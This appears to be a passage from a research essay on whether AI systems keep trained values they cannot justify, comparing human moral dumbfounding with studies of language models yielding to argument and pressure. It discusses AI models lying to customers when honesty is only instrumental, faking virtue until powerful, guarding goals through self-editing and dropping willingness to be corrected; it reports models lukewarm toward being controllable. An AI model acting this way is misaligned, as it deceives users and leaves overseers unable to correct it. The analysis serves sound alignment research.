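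The objection is also a problem for the dissolution claim. If people keep their judgments because they can nearly always come up with a reason they sincerely accept, then AI systems trained on human writing can probably come up with the same reasons. In that case, the third premise fails, and the disposition survives even if the fourth premise is true.

Another objection is that a few minutes of questioning isn't deep reflection. Lucassen distinguishes between an AI whose alignment holds up under a limited amount of reflection and one whose alignment would survive any amount, and the interviews can support only a claim about limited reflection. An AI might also do a lot of thinking in a short time. Karnofsky and his readers discussed a person whose mind ran 100 times faster than normal. Karnofsky thought that relying on such a person would be safe, and that Soares would agree. Two readers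 were less sure, and one of them pointed out that some people have reached very strange conclusions through reflection.

More time to think can't give an AI a reason for every value, because any chain of reasons has to end somewhere. However long the AI thinks, it will end up either with some values that it doesn't support with others or with no motive to do anything. Developers have no guarantee that the values it keeps will be the ones they trained.

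Parental love offers some evidence about whether dispositions survive longer reflection. People have known about its evolutionary origins for more than a century, and many biologists have thought about them throughout their careers while raising children.

### Feelings that people can't remove

People usually can't get rid of a feeling even after deciding that it is baseless, so they may keep it only because they are unable to drop it. An AI system that could rewrite itself wouldn't have that limitation.

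One reply is that dumbfounded participants kept a verdict they could easily have given up. All of them could choose "There is nothing wrong" in the computer task, and someone who chose it could still have found the story revolting. Haidt would answer that the feeling drives the verdict, so a person who cannot shed the feeling can hardly change the verdict. He may be right about strong feelings, but people sometimes judge against their disgust, as surgeons and parents of small babies have to.

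A better reply is that being able to remove a disposition doesn't give anyone a motive to remove it. Suppose two people are fiercely competitive and neither can say why winning matters. If they were offered a pill that removed the trait, the one who thinks it is the best thing about her would refuse, and the one who has spent years trying to relax would take it. None of the dumbfounding experiments asked participants whether they would take such a pill for their aversion to incest. Their answers would have shown whether they wanted to keep the judgment or merely couldn't get rid of it.

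An agent that cares about something has a reason to refuse changes that would make it stop caring, since its future self would no longer pursue it. The ability to edit itself could therefore make an AI system's trained disposition more durable if the system regards the disposition as its own, but it makes the disposition easy to remove if the system regards it as an intrusion. We can't infer from the human evidence which attitude a trained system will take.

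Yudkowsky and Soares accept that today's AI systems can't rewrite themselves at will either. But Herd points out that an assistant without that ability could still reach a conclusion about its goals once and act on it from then on, if it had even a little long-term memory.

### Emotion and other people's disapproval

Human taboos also have support that an AI may lack. People feel disgust and shame, and others punish them for breaking the rules. Herd argues more generally that a kind ten-year-old rarely becomes a sadist by twenty because the brain mechanisms behind empathy and social reward keep working as the child learns and reasons. Language models don't have these mechanisms, and Herd thinks their apparent values are closer to habits. He therefore thinks an AI would be freer than a person to reason its way to a new interpretation of its goals.

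This objection doesn't affect the refutation, because a mind that keeps a judgment through disgust still keeps it without a reason. But it is a serious problem for the forecast. The obvious response is that emotion matters here only because it holds a disposition in place when arguments don't, and that something else could do the same in an AI.

Herd describes how training might prevent AI systems from changing their goals. A system working on a long task earns its reward at the end, so if it switches to another goal halfway through, it fails and training discourages whatever caused the switch. This pressure weakens as switching becomes rare. Training ends up pushing just hard enough to prevent goal changes in the situations it covers, and a stronger temptation outside those situations may overcome that pressure. The same training also rewards the system for rethinking its subgoals, the habit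 Soares and Lucassen expect to spread.

Social disapproval seems less important to the human results than it first appears. Some people were dumbfounded even in online surveys, where no interviewer was present. They had learned the taboo from people who would have strongly disapproved of any other answer, but a disposition can outlast the disapproval that created it, at least for a while. An AI's disposition might outlast its training in the same way.

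### When a disposition gets in the way

The last objection is the hardest to answer. Julie and Mark are fictional, and a participant who condemns them gives up no plan or pleasure of her own. The closest any task in the original study came to requiring a sacrifice was the two dollars that people lost by refusing to sell their souls. An AI's trained disposition, however, could block goals that the AI constantly pursues. Soares argues in *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023) that developers can train an AI to avoid deception, but changing its habits doesn't change whether deceiving them would serve its goals, and a more capable AI will be better at noticing when it would.

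The claim about AI systems relies on the narrower premise rather than the general one, and the experiments on harmless stories barely test it. Some of the other evidence from humans favours it. Ethicists condemn eating meat far more often than other professors do, but they eat it about as often. This suggests that people can keep a moral judgment but stop acting on it when it becomes inconvenient, and conduct is what people would care about in an AI.

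Still, an AI doesn't have to drop one of two values because they conflict. Suppose an AI divides a fixed amount of effort *T* between finishing tasks and keeping its answers truthful, with *x* going to tasks and *T* − *x* to truthfulness, and rates outcomes by log *x* + log(*T* − *x*). This sum is largest when 1/*x* = 1/(*T* − *x*), which means *x* = *T*/2, so the AI splits its effort evenly. If it deleted its concern for truthfulness, its altered self would put everything into tasks, *T* − *x* would fall towards zero, and log(*T* − *x*) would fall without limit. The AI makes the decision with its present values, and by those values no outcome is worse. It therefore keeps both concerns, although each takes effort from the other and it has no further reason for either.

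If the same AI rated outcomes by 2*x* + (*T* − *x*) instead, it would put all its effort into tasks and none into truthfulness, even though it valued both. So whether a disposition survives a conflict depends on how the system trades it off against everything else it values. Real AI systems may not follow such a simple formula, and nobody can yet tell from how developers trained a system which of its dispositions would survive.

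Parental love is a better test than the incest taboo, because raising children takes a great deal of money and sleep, and most parents go on loving their children anyway. This answers the objection that people keep values they cannot justify only when doing so demands little of them. It doesn't answer the objection about emotion, because parental love is supported by emotions that an AI may lack.

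### A model trained never to deceive

Suppose developers train a model never to deceive users, without giving it a reason. A travel company uses the model to sell the last places on a walking holiday by Friday. A customer asks whether the hotel pool will be open. The pool will be closed, and the model predicts that she will book only if it tells her the pool will be open.

If a model can find no reason not to lie, whether it lies should depend on how honesty fits with its other goals. The general premise implies instead that it will lie.

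| What honesty is to the model | What happens when it examines the rule |
|---|---|
| Part of what it wants | It tells the truth, because a sale won by lying isn't the result it wants |
| A means to something else, such as repeat business | It lies when that serves the purpose better, for example if the customer will never come back |
| An obstacle that somebody else put there | It lies if it can find a way round the obstacle |
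| A bundle of narrow habits | It tells the truth if the question resembles the ones it met in training |

In the first row, the model can fail to find a reason and still be honest, much as people who are comfortable being dumbfounded still condemn the siblings. In the second, it has a reason, and that reason lets it lie. The fourth row reflects one of the possibilities Herd lists, that an apparently general value is really many small goals tied to particular situations. Developers who watched the model answer ordinary questions honestly would have trouble telling which row described it.

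The model might also supply its own reason for the rule. It has learned from its training text that lies hurt people who rely on them, and it may treat preventing that harm as the rule's purpose. It would then no longer be dumbfounded, but the rule wouldn't necessarily be safer. The model could conclude that this lie is harmless because the customer might love the holiday and forget about the pool. "Never deceive" could turn into "don't deceive when it hurts", with the model judging what hurts. An unexplained rule leaves fewer claims to dispute. Similarly, Julie and Mark's use of contraception is a problem for someone who condemns them because of inbreeding, but not for someone who says it's just wrong.

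This is some reason to doubt that explaining a rule to a model always makes the rule more stable. A good explanation should help the model apply the rule sensibly in new situations, but it also lets the model judge when the rule has no point, and the model may judge wrongly.

A single sale is also an easy test. Lucassen imagined giving GPT-4, then a leading model, 1,000 thought experiments in which helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty conflicted, and asking it to think until it had a stable set of values. He expected it to refuse to choose most of the time. If someone got it to choose, he expected it to reach conclusions that its developers never intended and that people would find bizarre. A model might tell the truth about the pool and still drop its rule against deception while working through the other 999 cases, because it had found a simple principle that settled most of them.

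### Persistence protects bad dispositions too

A mind that keeps honesty and kindness without reasons will keep harmful dispositions the same way. The AI that wants enormous cheesecakes is as secure in its goal as a loving parent. The commenter who told Bostock that trained motives would persist added that this could go badly. If developers have been rewarding a model for displays of virtue, it may have learned to display virtue without caring about it, and would drop the act once it had enough power.

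People's tendency to keep values they cannot justify also preserved opposition to interracial marriage long after many of the arguments for it had stopped convincing anyone. Someone who wanted that opposition to end would have been glad if people had dropped attitudes they couldn't justify.

*Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* argues that reflection could improve an AI's values, contrary to the fear that it destroys good ones. If an AI starts out close enough to wanting what people want, it should be able to work out that its picture of their values is imperfect and that it needs to learn more. Reflection would then correct its remaining faults. This would require the AI to give up dispositions it finds to be mistaken, so it fits poorly with the hope that trained dispositions will survive whatever the AI thinks about them. Both hopes can be met only if the AI drops the bad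 dispositions and keeps the good ones, and it would have to tell them apart using values that came from the same training.

Herd suggests that an AI may at some point settle what its goals are and then guard them against further change. He once hoped that this would lock in good behaviour while systems were still fairly weak. He now thinks such early lock-in is unlikely by default, because an AI that is about to fix its goals permanently has strong reason to examine them first.

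Carlsmith argues that developers shouldn't be aiming for perfect values at this stage. He would prefer an AI that refuses to take part in something abhorrent but doesn't resist retraining or shutdown. Such a system would keep its honesty when it argued with itself and still let its developers correct their mistakes. But its willingness to accept correction is also a trained disposition, and it would interfere with almost any other goal the AI had. If the narrower premise is true, a reflective AI would drop that willingness among the first, and its developers could no longer fix whatever went wrong afterwards.

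## What language models do when their moral reasons are challenged

Researchers can question a language model much as Scott Murphy questioned students about Julie and Mark. They can also restart the same model from the same state and challenge it in a different way, which is impossible with a person. That should make it easier to find out whether a model keeps a judgment after losing its reasons for it. But most researchers have asked a simpler question, whether models agree with people, and a model could agree about every case without having any reasons. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 on the ethical competence of language models, and say that existing evaluations focus mainly on this kind of agreement about carefully chosen cases.

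### Whether the stated reasons produce the verdict

Current models usually answer the Heinz dilemma with a polished argument about human dignity or the limits of property rights. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (March 2026), Kasat, Singh and colleagues tested whether such arguments fit the choices that models make. They gave six dilemmas to 13 models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. Each model answered in three ways: directly, after reasoning step by step, and in the role of a moral philosopher. Other language models then sorted the answers into Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. People at the lowest stages cite punishment and self-interest, those at the middle stages cite other people's expectations and the law, and those at the top two appeal to abstract principles.

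The judges put 86% of the models' answers in the top two stages, compared with roughly 20% for human adults. About half of adults reason at the fourth stage, but only 10% of the models' answers fell there. Small models did nearly as well as large ones. These figures mainly suggest that models have learned how thoughtful people write.

Kasat and colleagues also compared the stage of each justification with the stage of the choice it defended. The two were fairly closely associated overall (0.61, where 1 would be perfect). But some models tended to give principled arguments for choices that better fitted the third or fourth stage. The gap was widest for GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and narrowest for two large models trained to reason at length, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B Thinking.

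This gap is hard to interpret because Kohlberg designed his stages to classify reasons, so a choice alone doesn't belong to any stage. Heinz might leave the drug alone because he fears prison or because he respects the law on principle. The sorting also relied on language models that had learned to write in the same high-minded style, and Kasat and colleagues say that future work should check it against human readers. The mismatches are a reason for suspicion, but we can't tell from them how often a model argues for one thing and chooses another.

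Even if a model's stated reasons perfectly matched its choice, that wouldn't show that the reasons produced the choice. A press secretary's arguments match the president's policy, but they didn't produce it. Kasat and colleagues cite earlier work on this problem, including a 2025 paper by Yanda Chen and others, which found that the written reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 often didn't reflect how the models had reached their answers.

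To find out what produces a verdict, researchers have to change a possible cause and see whether the verdict changes. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) did this inside 14 models in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers as it reads. For each moral concern, such as care or sanctity, the researchers averaged those numbers over stories about it and subtracted the average for a set of contrasting stories to get a direction *v*. While a model was answering a question, they replaced its internal state *h* with *h* + *αv*, where *α* sets the strength of the change. The model's answers shifted as expected for that concern.

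As in the hypnosis experiment, the researchers changed a verdict without giving a reason. Written reasons can still affect the verdict, because a model that reasons before answering has that reasoning in its context when it answers, and a bad argument there can change the answer.

Yu and colleagues also found that models distinguish between moral concerns before developers train them to be helpful assistants, and that the later training changes only parts of this pattern. Much of a model's disapproval of disloyalty, for example, may come from the text it first learned from. If so, developers who want to know whether a value will last need to examine that text as well as the rewards they used later.

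### Giving models the dumbfounding stories

*Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* tested GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5 on the kind of harmless but offensive story that dumbfounds people. The models condemned the acts slightly less than people did. The models' ratings of wrongness followed how bothersome an act seemed more than how harmful it seemed, as Haidt and his colleagues had found in people in 1993.

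The resemblance may be shallow. These stories and the arguments about them are all over the internet, so a model may be repeating what people say about eating the family dog. Dumbfounding also requires more than condemning a harmless act. A person must keep condemning it after their reasons have been refuted, and the main findings, which concern the models' verdicts and conduct, don't show what a model does at that point.

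More surprisingly, when GPT-5 was acting as an agent, it consistently condemned the acts but often agreed to help with them. It always refused in a control case where the user openly intended harm. This resembles the behavior of the ethicists who condemn eating meat but eat it anyway. A kinder interpretation is that GPT-5 may have learned not to refuse harmless requests out of disgust, just as a librarian might fetch a book she finds disgusting because she doesn't think her disgust gives her the right to refuse.

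A proper dumbfounding experiment on a model would answer each of its reasons in turn, then offer it the three answers that McHugh and colleagues offered people. It would also need to check the model's beliefs. Royzman and colleagues could only ask the same students twice, but researchers can restart a model. They could ask one copy before any argument whether the siblings' relationship will suffer, and ask another copy after the argument, to see whether the model had changed its belief or merely stopped mentioning it.

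A model might also never run out of arguments. People in interviews give up after a few minutes, but a model can produce a twentieth argument as easily as a second. Researchers would have to decide whether each new argument counts as a reason.

### Telling an argument from pressure

When a user objects and the model changes its verdict, the user's argument may have persuaded it, or it may have just given way. A single conversation can't show which. Suppose a model changes 5% of its verdicts when the user only repeats the question, 45% when the user objects with a silly argument, and 50% when the user objects with a good one. Forty points of the change come from the user objecting with any argument at all, and only five from the argument's quality. If the figures were 5%, 10% and 50%, forty points would come from the argument's quality. Paxton and colleagues compared weak and strong arguments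 about Julie and Mark for much the same reason.

Some experiments change a story's wording without giving the model any argument. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (Saim and Jiang, 2026) added feelings to first-person stories. For example, a parent cut a teenage daughter off from the internet "feeling relief" in one version and "feeling sadness" in another. Seven models rated each act from 1 to 7. Pleasant feelings usually made the ratings more favourable, and unpleasant ones usually made them less favourable. The average shifts were +1.21 and −1.15 for Qwen-3-8B, a small model, and +0.12 and −0.24 for GPT-5.1.

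The researchers also used sets of four nearly identical claims, two reasonable and two not. For example, a woman can reasonably expect her boyfriend to take her to dinner because it's their anniversary, but not because she cheated on him. When the narrator had an unpleasant feeling, Llama-3.1-8B rated the unreasonable claims above the reasonable ones in 20% of the sets. GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash did so in only 3% or 4%, whether the feeling was pleasant or unpleasant. Capability doesn't fully explain the difference, since the fairly small Qwen-3-30B did about as well as those two models.

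Some of the shifts were reasonable. Remorse made models more lenient, and people often think better of someone who regrets what they did. Saim and Jiang report that humans didn't show the models' pattern, but they tested only four people, whose average ratings under unpleasant feelings shifted by between −0.26 and +0.85. The experiment shows that small models are easily swayed by a detail that has little to do with the question. It provides less evidence about whether they would give up a judgment after finding no reason for it.

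Other changes of wording also affect models' verdicts. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes experiments by Cheung, Maier and Lieder that compared four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, with people. The models favoured doing nothing more than people did, and some changed their verdict depending on whether acting meant answering yes or no. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) rewrote posts from a forum where people ask who was to blame for a quarrel. One version added only that all the writer's friends agreed with them. Many kinds of rewording made the models' verdicts unstable.

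### Endorsement without a reason

In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) told nine models that experts or most people favoured a certain answer, without saying why. Each moral question had two possible answers, one of which the benchmark counted as correct. The table shows how often some of the models abandoned a correct moral answer after a strongly worded endorsement of the other one.

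| Model | Answering directly | Reasoning first | Told to ignore other people's views |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13% | 34% | 4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68% | 49% | 16% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 10% | 31% | 1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 12% | 91% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 36% | 52% | 29% |
| Average of all nine | 37% | 51% | 16% |

Six of the nine models were more likely to give way when they reasoned before answering. The very small Llama-3.2-1B accounts for about two thirds of the rise in the average, but GPT-4o also gave way far more often. Kim and Flanigan classified the written reasoning in cases where a model had given way. In 82% of the moral cases, the endorsement had influenced the reasoning itself. In another 16%, the model reached the correct answer in its reasoning and then gave the endorsed one. The first pattern looks like human rationalization, with the model building a case for a conclusion that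 someone else had suggested.

A one-sentence instruction to judge independently cut the average from 37% to 16%. Much of the original yielding was therefore probably a response to what the user seemed to want. Some of the models may have treated the endorsement as part of the task, like the students who thought the interviewer wanted them to answer as though no harm were possible.

Kim and Flanigan go further and conclude that models can't tell helpful moral pressure from harmful pressure. They divide how often models correct a wrong answer under a helpful endorsement by how often models abandon a right answer under a misleading one. The average ratio was 1.58 for factual questions and 1.04 for moral ones, so on moral questions the models followed both kinds of pressure about equally.

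But before any pressure, the models answered only 50.3% of the moral questions correctly, which is no better than chance. That alone could explain the ratio. In both conditions the endorsement contradicts the model's own answer, and the only difference is which answer is labeled correct in the benchmark. If the models' judgments are unrelated to those labels, the two rates will be about the same however the models respond to pressure.

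The low score is odd. Saim and Jiang took their claims about dinner from the same benchmark, and Llama-3.1-8B, which appears in both papers, usually did not rate the unreasonable claims higher. Comparing averages within a set is easier, but something may have gone wrong when Kim and Flanigan turned the questions into a choice between two answers. The rates in the table are still useful for judging how often models give way when someone contradicts them.

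### Ten rounds of argument

Longer exchanges are more like a dumbfounding interview. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models argue for ten rounds about moral dilemmas and about whether to answer risky requests. The models debated freely in some conversations, while in others one model tried to persuade the other with a particular technique, such as presenting relevant facts or mentioning that people of high status held the view. The table gives the percentage of cases in which a model's stated position had changed by the end.

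| Model | Free debate | Relevant facts | High-status supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55% | 73% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25% | 27% | 15% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44% | 38% | 42% |

If the models were responding mainly to evidence, facts should have worked much better than status. Facts did work much better on Claude Sonnet 4 and somewhat better on GPT-5, but not on the other two models. This is only a rough test, because a model told to mention high-status supporters could also have made some good arguments over ten rounds. The percentages also combine 30 moral dilemmas with 30 risky requests, so they aren't rates for moral judgment alone. Geng and colleagues compared each model's first answer with its last, so the figures include any changes that would have happened if they had just asked twice.

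The researchers also tested behaviour by giving the models tasks in which choosing one action or tool over another implied a position. After free debate, Claude Sonnet 4 had changed its stated position in 25% of cases and its behaviour in 40%. For GPT-5, the figures were 55% and 41%. When the researchers varied the length of the conversation, stated positions changed mostly in the early rounds, while behaviour kept changing as the conversation continued. A study that stopped after two rounds and recorded only stated positions could therefore miss much of the change.

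Other studies find that models are easier to shift on moral questions than on some others, or that models differ widely in how easily they shift. In *Who Flips?* (2026), models faced plausible arguments for wrong answers and gave up correct ones more readily on topics such as moral disputes and law than on mathematics. *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (2026) tested models that can read images. Contradicting a model's first moral judgment made every model less accurate on one benchmark, but on a second, most of the larger models didn't change significantly and a few other models improved. In one set of debates in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), Gemini changed its verdict on 41.2% of the dilemmas and its opponent on 0.6%, or six dilemmas.

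The model that changed its mind six times in about a thousand dilemmas may have had a good answer to everything Gemini wrote, or it may have ignored Gemini. When GPT-5 changed its position, it may have lost its reasons for the old one or found better reasons for the new one. Counting verdicts can't distinguish these possibilities, and the same is true for the 68% of participants who never came to approve of Julie and Mark. To test the claim that AI systems drop dispositions they can't justify, an experiment would have to check whether the model still had a reason at the end, and none of these experiments did.

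### What models say about being changed

A survey posted online in late 2025 asked 22 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI a question similar to the one about a pill that removes a trait. For each of 173 traits, such as "honest", "deceptive" and "slow", it asked how much the model would want its developers to give it more or less of that trait. The person who ran the survey had already scored the traits for how well they fit a safe AI system.

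Every model opposed becoming more deceptive, harmful or power-seeking. The correlation between wanting a change and that change's safety score was between about 0.6 and 0.7 for Anthropic's models, but only 0.04 for xAI's Grok 4.1, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Most models wanted to be more helpful and honest, but they were lukewarm or hostile towards becoming more "controllable" or "obedient". If those answers reflect real preferences, willingness to accept correction is among the dispositions the models were least attached to.

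There are good reasons to doubt that these answers mean much. A model could object to becoming more "deceptive" because the word is unpleasant, without considering what the change would involve. Adjusting for how pleasant people find each word reduced the correlations by 31% to 77% for models from every developer except xAI, and made them negative for Grok. The models also had nothing at stake, since nobody was going to change them. GPT-4o opposed becoming more sycophantic, though users had widely criticized it for flattering them. Developers train models to give answers that people approve of, and people would obviously approve of "I would not like to be more deceptive."

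The survey also covered traits that are easy to defend. To test for dumbfounding, researchers would have to ask about a trait after the model had conceded that it had no reason for it. A model that says it would keep the trait anyway would resemble the competitive person who refuses the pill. A better test would describe the behaviour in neutral words and let the model choose between two actual versions of itself.

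### Training a model with the reasons

In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic explains most of the conduct it asks for, but it doesn't want all of that conduct to depend on the explanations. The constitution includes a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to make weapons that could kill huge numbers of people. Anthropic asks Claude to keep to these even when an argument against them seems compelling. Claude may admit that the argument is interesting and plausible, but should still refuse. Anthropic also wants Claude's honesty not to depend on its reasoning about why honesty is valuable, though it hopes Claude will see the value too.

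This is close to asking a model to be comfortable with being dumbfounded if it loses the argument. The request makes sense as a precaution, because someone who can be argued out of anything is at the mercy of whoever argues best. But it states what Anthropic wants and doesn't show that training has produced a disposition that survives a lost argument.

According to Kasat and colleagues, Zhiyu An and Wan Du showed in 2025 that rewarding models for structured moral reasoning can improve their decisions in situations unlike those in training. This is an advantage because a rule learned from examples alone may not extend beyond them. But applying a value in new situations is different from keeping it after someone has attacked the reason for it.

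A direct comparison would train two copies of the same model to behave identically, for instance by never flattering users about their work. One copy would also learn the reason, that people need accurate feedback to improve. A third copy could receive the same behavioral training plus an equal amount of unrelated text, in case extra text alone makes the behavior harder to change. Researchers would then tell each copy that flattery has turned out to help people improve, and see whether it still avoids flattering users.

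The copy with the reason might resist longest because it understands the harm flattery does, or it might give in first because users can refute its reason. A fair experiment would also include users to whom the reason doesn't apply, such as someone who wants a kind word about a poem by a dying friend. Giving in may be good judgment in such cases, and an experimenter who counted every departure from the rule as a failure would favour the copy that understood the rule least.

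### Longer reflection and self-alteration

Geng and colleagues used conversations of up to ten rounds and, in a separate reading test, texts of up to 80,000 words. In the reading test, which covered political questions, blanking out the sentences most relevant to a question didn't consistently reduce the shift in the model's position, so the text as a whole seemed to matter more than any particular argument in it. A model that thought about its values for a long time would also fill its context with text, so its values might drift for reasons unrelated to the quality of its thinking.

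The researchers also measured positions immediately after each conversation, and they note that they don't know how long the changes last. In an ordinary chatbot, the changes often end with the conversation. The argument is in the model's context and its parameters stay the same, so a new conversation starts with the old disposition. People in the dumbfounding interviews, by contrast, left with a memory of having lost the argument. Models with long-term memory can also carry a conclusion forward. Researchers could test them by letting a model record that it found no reason for some disposition, then checking its behaviour over several weeks of unrelated work.

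None of these experiments let a model change itself. Yu and colleagues altered models' moral answers by intervening on their internals, but the researchers chose the direction and strength of the change. To test whether a model would keep a habit it cannot justify, researchers could have it examine a harmless trained habit and, once it conceded that it had no reason for the habit, let it select the examples used to train its next version. If the next version still had the habit, they would need to know whether the model had kept it deliberately or had just not acted to remove it. They could find out by arranging for the habit to slightly worsen the model's performance on another task.
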